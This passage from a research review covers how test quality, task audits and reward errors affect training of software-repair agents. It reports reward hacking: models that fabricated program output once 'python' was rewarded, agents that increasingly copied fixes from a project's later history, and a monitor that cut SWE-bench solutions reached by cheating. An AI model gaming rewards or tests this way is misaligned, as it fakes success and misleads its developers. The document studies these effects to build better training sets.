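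Model-written issue reports did about as well as real ones, which is reassuring because injected bugs have no original issue. But experiments of this size can detect only large effects. Removing the 6.5 percent of SWE-smith's training attempts that Rajan judged wrong would probably make no visible difference in comparisons with errors of 1.5 points or more.

### Imitation without tests

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, dispense with tests altogether. They pick a function from a working project and tell a model that it has a certain kind of problem, chosen at random from a list of 51. The model makes whatever change it thinks appropriate and describes the change as a pull request. In a second attempt, the model receives only this description and tries to make the same change. The check compares the lines of the two patches:

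r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

Here P₁ is the set of lines in the first patch and P₂ the set in the second, so r is the share of lines in the first patch that also appear in the second. Shen and colleagues call an attempt "hard-verified" if r is 1, "soft-verified" if it is between 0 and 1, and "unverified" if it is 0. They found that the degree of verification had minimal effect on the trained models at the scales they tested.

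Shen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model solved 49.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified, or 54.2 percent with a longer context window. SWE-smith's model of the same size, trained on attempts that had passed tests, solved 40.2 percent. The two systems used different starting models and teachers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of removing the tests, but the result shows that imitation can work well without them. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches SWE-smith's performance at one fifty-seventh of the cost.

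Their explanation is that an attempt can teach useful skills, such as finding the relevant code and turning an instruction into an edit, even if the final patch is not fully correct. This is plausible because the model learns from every step, and many steps are searching and reading.

However, line overlap doesn't reliably show whether a patch is correct. Suppose the first patch to `page_count` contains the original line, `max(1, (items + size - 1) // size)`. A second patch that uses `max(1, -(-items // size))` is also correct, but it shares no line with the first, so r is 0. A patch that includes the original line but breaks another function has an r of 1, because the formula ignores extra lines. Correct patches can therefore end up among the unverified attempts and wrong ones among the hard-verified attempts. The experiment is good evidence that this filter adds little, but weaker evidence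 that wrong patches are harmless.

Imitation also needs a capable teacher. Shen and colleagues note that a student model rarely exceeds its teacher by much, so the strongest models may need reinforcement learning to improve.

### How reinforcement learning uses test results

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. (Some versions also divide these differences by the spread of the rewards, which changes their size but not their sign.)

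If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common. Early in a run by Liu and colleagues on mined tasks from R2E-Gym, 35.0 percent of attempts were in groups where every attempt failed, and 16.6 percent in groups where every attempt passed.

Comparing attempts within a group means that one wrong test result affects all of them. Suppose four of eight patches for `page_count` are correct and four are wrong:

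| What the tests do | Average reward | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge every patch correctly | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Accept two of the wrong patches | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 for two, −0.75 for two |
| Reject two of the correct patches | 0.25 | +0.75 for two, −0.25 for two | −0.25 |

When the tests accept two wrong patches, training reinforces them as strongly as the correct patches, and the correct patches lose half their advantage. Training can also discourage correct patches. If the tests reject two of them, it discourages those patches as much as the wrong ones.

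The mined pandas task had a similar effect, because its hidden test requires the exact wording of a warning that the issue doesn't quote. In one group, all eight patches added a warning. The two that used the developers' exact wording passed, and four others failed only the test that checks the wording. The model therefore learned to prefer the developers' wording over equally good alternatives.

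Zhang and colleagues followed this task through six groups in two training runs. Eight patches earned a reward, and another 15 failed only that test. When they removed the test's check on the message, 11 of the 15 passed. An injected bug that deletes a warning could mislead training in the same way.

### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful tasks

Many builders drop tasks that a model never solves. This pass-rate filter uses only the solve rate and does not check the tests. To find out what such a filter removes, Zhang and colleagues examined three training runs on the same 512 mined tasks from SWE-Gym. Their audit had found that 142 of these tasks have tests that reject correct fixes. The runs produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts, and the model could learn from the 2,365 groups that had unequal rewards.

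| Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes | Never solved before training | Sometimes solved before training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | 57 | 85 |
| Share of the 512 tasks | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Groups with unequal rewards | 21 | 461 |
| Share of the 2,365 such groups | 0.9% | 19.5% |

Dropping the tasks that are never solved would remove 40 percent of the faulty tasks but only 4 percent of the groups of attempts through which faulty tasks affect the model. For most never-solved tasks, all eight attempts fail, which wastes computation but doesn't affect the model. The filter keeps the faulty tasks that are sometimes solved, which do affect what the model learns.

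Even a task that the agent almost never solves can mislead it. In the moto task described earlier, the tests require a change to a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 training attempts, 30 failed only the test of that function. A single attempt changed the function, and it was the only one to earn a reward. In that attempt's group of eight, training therefore rewarded the agent for doing more than the issue asked.

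The 19.5 percent figure includes groups in which the tests may have ranked the patches correctly despite the faulty assertion. To see how often the assertion mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed it and reran the tests on failed patches, which was possible for 20 of the 85 sometimes-solved tasks. Of 515 failed patches, 153 then passed. These patches appeared in 26 of the 49 groups with unequal rewards. The share of affected groups falls from 19.5 to 12.2 percent if both auditing models must agree that a task is faulty.

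Liu and colleagues tested a similar filter during training on R2E-Gym, retiring any task after the model failed all eight attempts in three consecutive groups. The filter reduced wasted attempts, but the model averaged 53.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified with it and 53.9 percent without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The same reasoning applies to injected bugs, because it depends only on the rewards. Suppose a bug deletes the body of `page_count`, the task statement doesn't say what to return for an empty list, and a quarter of attempts guess the 1 that the tests expect. The task could pass a filter based on solve rate, and training would discourage the attempts that returned 0.

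### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then measured whether removing faulty tasks produces a better agent. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set that used different random seeds:

- The original set contains SWE-Gym tasks with their original statements and tests.
- The filtered set replaces the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solves.
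- The audited set contains only tasks that passed the audit, some of them with repaired statements.
- The fourth set is the audited set with extra tests that catch some wrong patches.

The original and audited sets share 314 tasks and have nearly the same average solve rate before training (48.3 and 49.8 percent). Only 42 tasks in the audited set have repaired statements, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The original set was already better than a random draw from SWE-Gym because Zhang and colleagues had removed broken environments and vague statements. They had also limited never-solved tasks to 15 percent of the set, compared with 54 percent of the pool it was drawn from.

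They evaluated the agents on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the revised SWE-Bench Pro, all from projects that don't appear in training:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% (± 2.1) | 53.5% (± 2.1) | 1.4 |
| Filtered by solve rate | 61.3% (± 2.1) | 51.4% (± 3.0) | 0.9 |
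| Audited | 62.6% (± 1.1) | 56.2% (± 1.3) | 3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% (± 1.0) | 57.3% (± 3.7) | 4.5 |

Agents trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than agents trained on the original set. Averaged over both benchmarks, the three audited runs gained 2.8 to 5.1 points and the three original runs gained 0.4 to 2.3. If the two sets were equally good, the audited runs would take all three top places by chance one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that the audit helped, but with only three runs per set, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

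The evidence against the pass-rate filter is weaker because it depends on one of three runs, which scored 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would have been 2.3 points, larger than the original set's. The audited set, however, stays at least 1.6 points ahead of the filtered set whichever single run is left out. The experiment therefore shows fairly well that the filter was no substitute for the audit, but it does not show that filtering has no benefit.

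The benefit of auditing appeared late in training. On 100 separate tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to track progress, agents trained on the original set scored 52.5 percent at step 30 but fell to 48.0 percent by step 80, while those trained on the audited set ended at 53.0 percent. The final comparison uses each run's best checkpoint on these tasks, so it measures the original runs near their peak. The difference might be larger if every run were trained for a fixed 80 steps.

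The audited set gave the best results even though the filtered set had more groups with unequal rewards, which are the ones the model can learn from (70.8 percent, against 65.9 percent for the audited set and 61.6 percent for the original). The audited set may have done better because the other two sets gave more misleading rewards. In each, about a fifth of the groups with unequal rewards came from tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. It may also have done better because its hardest tasks could be solved. Tasks that the untrained model never solved supplied 6.9 percent of the audited set's groups with unequal rewards, against 2.6 percent in the original set. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

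All these tasks are mined. For injected bugs, the benefit of auditing should depend on how often the tests require something the agent can't know, so it would probably be smaller for small edits than for deleted functions with vague problem statements.

### Filtering larger collections

Liu and colleagues compared two much larger sets of mined tasks, each with 7,500 tasks and the same mix of sources. Their audit had accepted every task in one set, while tasks in the other had passed only the before-and-after check. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the accepted tasks did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the runs. By step 250, it had succeeded on all eight attempts in a group for 35.3 percent of its tasks, compared with 23.8 percent for the other run.

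The second set, labeled unfiltered, has a larger share of faulty tasks than an ordinary collection would. Of its 7,500 tasks, 6,843 (91 percent) had failed the audit, compared with 58 percent of all the tasks audited. Comparing this set with the sound tasks therefore probably exaggerates what a builder would gain by filtering a typical collection. The rejected tasks also have different faults, including loose tests, overly strict tests and incomplete reference fixes, so the result doesn't show which fault does the most harm.

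*The Verification Horizon* reports similar benefits from filtering with its automated quality judge. The Qwen team trained one of its internal models on the filtered tasks and saw gains on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Results on SWE-bench Verified were about the same with and without the filter. The report shows these results as training curves and gives no numbers for the gains.

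In all three experiments, better mined tasks produced better agents, but only Zhang and colleagues show how much the result varies between runs. The experiments mainly change which tasks the model sees, so they provide little evidence about the separate effect of tests that accept wrong patches.

### When wrong answers earn a reward

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the effect of wrong rewards on arithmetic, where they could check every answer. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced errors into the rewards:

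| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
| --- | --- |
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a certain format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

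A model can learn to avoid the rejected format and still improve at arithmetic. Accepting near misses is more damaging. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned the reward, so the rewards within each group were almost always equal and the model had little to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models included them in different ways. "Certainly" fits at the start of a correct solution. To include "python", a model wrote a program and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this habit, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic. The initial rate of wrong rewards didn't predict the outcome, because a rare error can become common once the model learns to exploit it.

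Arithmetic is much simpler than repairing software, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to software repair. But they are a reason to check whether a loophole works on many tasks. The wrong repair that assumes five items per page passes the tests for only one `page_count` bug, while copying the original code from the project's history works on every task whose history contains it.

In one run on mined tasks, Liu and colleagues left each project's later history in place. The share of attempts that used a command reaching past the current version rose from about 5 percent at step 10 to 99 percent by step 200. The same shortcut could spread in training on injected bugs.

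The model seems to respond differently to loopholes specific to one task. Zhang and colleagues wrote extra tests for some tasks, and these rejected about 19 percent of the patches that had passed the original tests. That share stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Tests that reject correct fixes may also do more harm in software than in arithmetic. An arithmetic model can learn to avoid a forbidden format on every problem, but the unstated requirements in bug-fix tests usually differ from bug to bug, so a model can't learn one habit that satisfies them all. This may be why accuracy on the original set in Zhang's experiment declined instead of catching up, although 80 steps is a short run.

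The Qwen team combined its quality filter with a monitor for shortcuts. It reports in *The Verification Horizon* that, across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. These figures reflect the filter and the monitor together, so they don't isolate the effect of filtering the tasks.

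Some builders use a model to judge patches, alongside the tests or instead of them. A judge that is good at choosing the best of several patches may still be unfit to assign rewards in training. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two judges that were almost equally good at choosing the best attempt, raising the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the judges were used to assign rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The second judge was worse at separating successes from failures across all the attempts, and its scores were a less reliable guide to whether a patch was correct.

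When Shum and colleagues added their final judge to the test results, the trained agent improved by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests the tests alone miss useful information. However, they trained the judge on attempts that tests had labelled, some of them on SWE-smith tasks, so it may have learned some of the tests' mistakes.

### Do stronger tests train better agents?

The two direct comparisons of stronger tests reached different results. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 mined tasks for which their audit had found a wrong patch that earned full reward. One run used the original tests and the other used strengthened tests on the same tasks. The run with strengthened tests led at every point of comparison and reached 59.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified at step 200. The other never exceeded 55.5 percent through step 350. (The untrained model scored 47.4 percent, so even tasks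 with loose tests taught it a good deal.)

Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit. Adding tests to the audited set changed the average score by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure depends on a single run that scored 61.6 percent, while the other two scored 55.6 and 54.9. But their experiment was a much weaker test of the idea:

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
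| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with new or stricter tests | All 4,889 | 143 of 512 (28%) |
| Wrong patches that the tests target | Partial fixes and shortcuts | Patches that break something that used to work |
| Runs per set | 1 | 3 |
| Length of training | At least 350 steps | 80 steps |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | Removed from training | Kept |

The results may not conflict. If strengthening every task's tests gains 3.6 points, and the gain scales in proportion to the share of tasks strengthened, strengthening 28 percent of them should gain about one point. Zhang and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.5 points, but their runs varied too much to distinguish a one-point gain from no gain. Their tests also caught only a quarter of the known kinds of wrong patch in a sample from training, which would further reduce the expected gain.

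The rule for removing solved tasks may have increased the benefit that Liu and colleagues measured from stronger tests. If eight patches pass loose tests, the task leaves training even if some of the patches are wrong. By step 250, the rule had removed 40.9 percent of tasks from the run with the original tests and 29.0 percent from the run with stronger tests. Stronger tests may have helped partly by keeping tasks in training until the model had learned to solve them, so a builder who doesn't remove solved tasks might see a smaller gain.

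Chance could also explain some of the gap. In other experiments, Liu and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as normal variation between runs. The 3.6-point gap is larger, and the lead at every checkpoint makes a single lucky measurement less likely. But checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the experiment needs repeating.

The benchmarks' tests accept some wrong patches, so an agent could learn to write fewer wrong patches without scoring higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared how often the two agents' patches passed the new tests. In the two pairs of runs they could compare, patches from the agent trained with those tests passed only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. This suggests, more reliably than the benchmark scores do, that training with the new tests hardly changed how the agent wrote patches, at least within 80 steps.

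Training reward is also an unreliable way to compare the training sets. Adding the new tests lowered the reward by about 13 points on the tasks that received them, but using those tests to regrade patches from the run without them lowered it by about as much. The set filtered by pass rate had the highest training reward of the four, 60.6 percent, but produced one of the smallest gains on new tasks. Builders who compare training sets therefore need a separate benchmark, preferably one whose tests they have also checked against wrong patches.

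The results support strengthening tests when most tasks in a collection have weak ones, but the evidence that this produces a better agent comes from one pair of runs. Stronger tests could bring the same benefit for injected bugs, since Rajan found that tests accepted wrong patches for them about as often as for mined tasks. The benefit would depend on whether the new tests catch incomplete repairs, because an agent can easily fix one symptom of an injected bug and miss another.

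### Reinforcement learning on injected bugs

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reinforcement learning with injected bugs. They compared different kinds of bugs and different rewards for creating them, but every bug had to pass the same consistency checks, so the comparisons don't test the effect of task validity.

The trivial bugs that came from a simple request gave the worst results. Telling the injecting agent to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and a mixture of removed code and reversed historical changes worked best. This agrees with the imitation results for SWE-smith, where training on modified functions produced the worst model and training on reversed pull requests produced the best. The two studies used different models and training methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that the kind of bug matters.

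Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs, using a fixed collection from earlier runs. They had removed duplicates and kept only valid bugs that an agent had solved. Even with this filtering, the model did worse than one that kept creating new bugs as it learned. They attribute the gap to the second model's changing supply of tasks and to what it learned by creating bugs.

The full self-play system gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained in the same containers on human-written or human-edited issues and their tests. This may be because self-play gives the repairing agent test code, which leaves fewer requirements unstated. But the two systems also differ in their bugs and in whether the model learns to create them, so the comparison can't show that clearer specifications caused the lead.

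Rewarding the injecting agent according to the solve rate made almost no difference to the final agent. Wei and colleagues suggest that tasks that are too easy or too hard make training less efficient but don't harm the model. This fits the group calculation, in which the model learns nothing from a task if all attempts pass or all fail. Their explanation doesn't apply to a task that some attempts pass by guessing an unstated requirement, because the model then learns from the guess.
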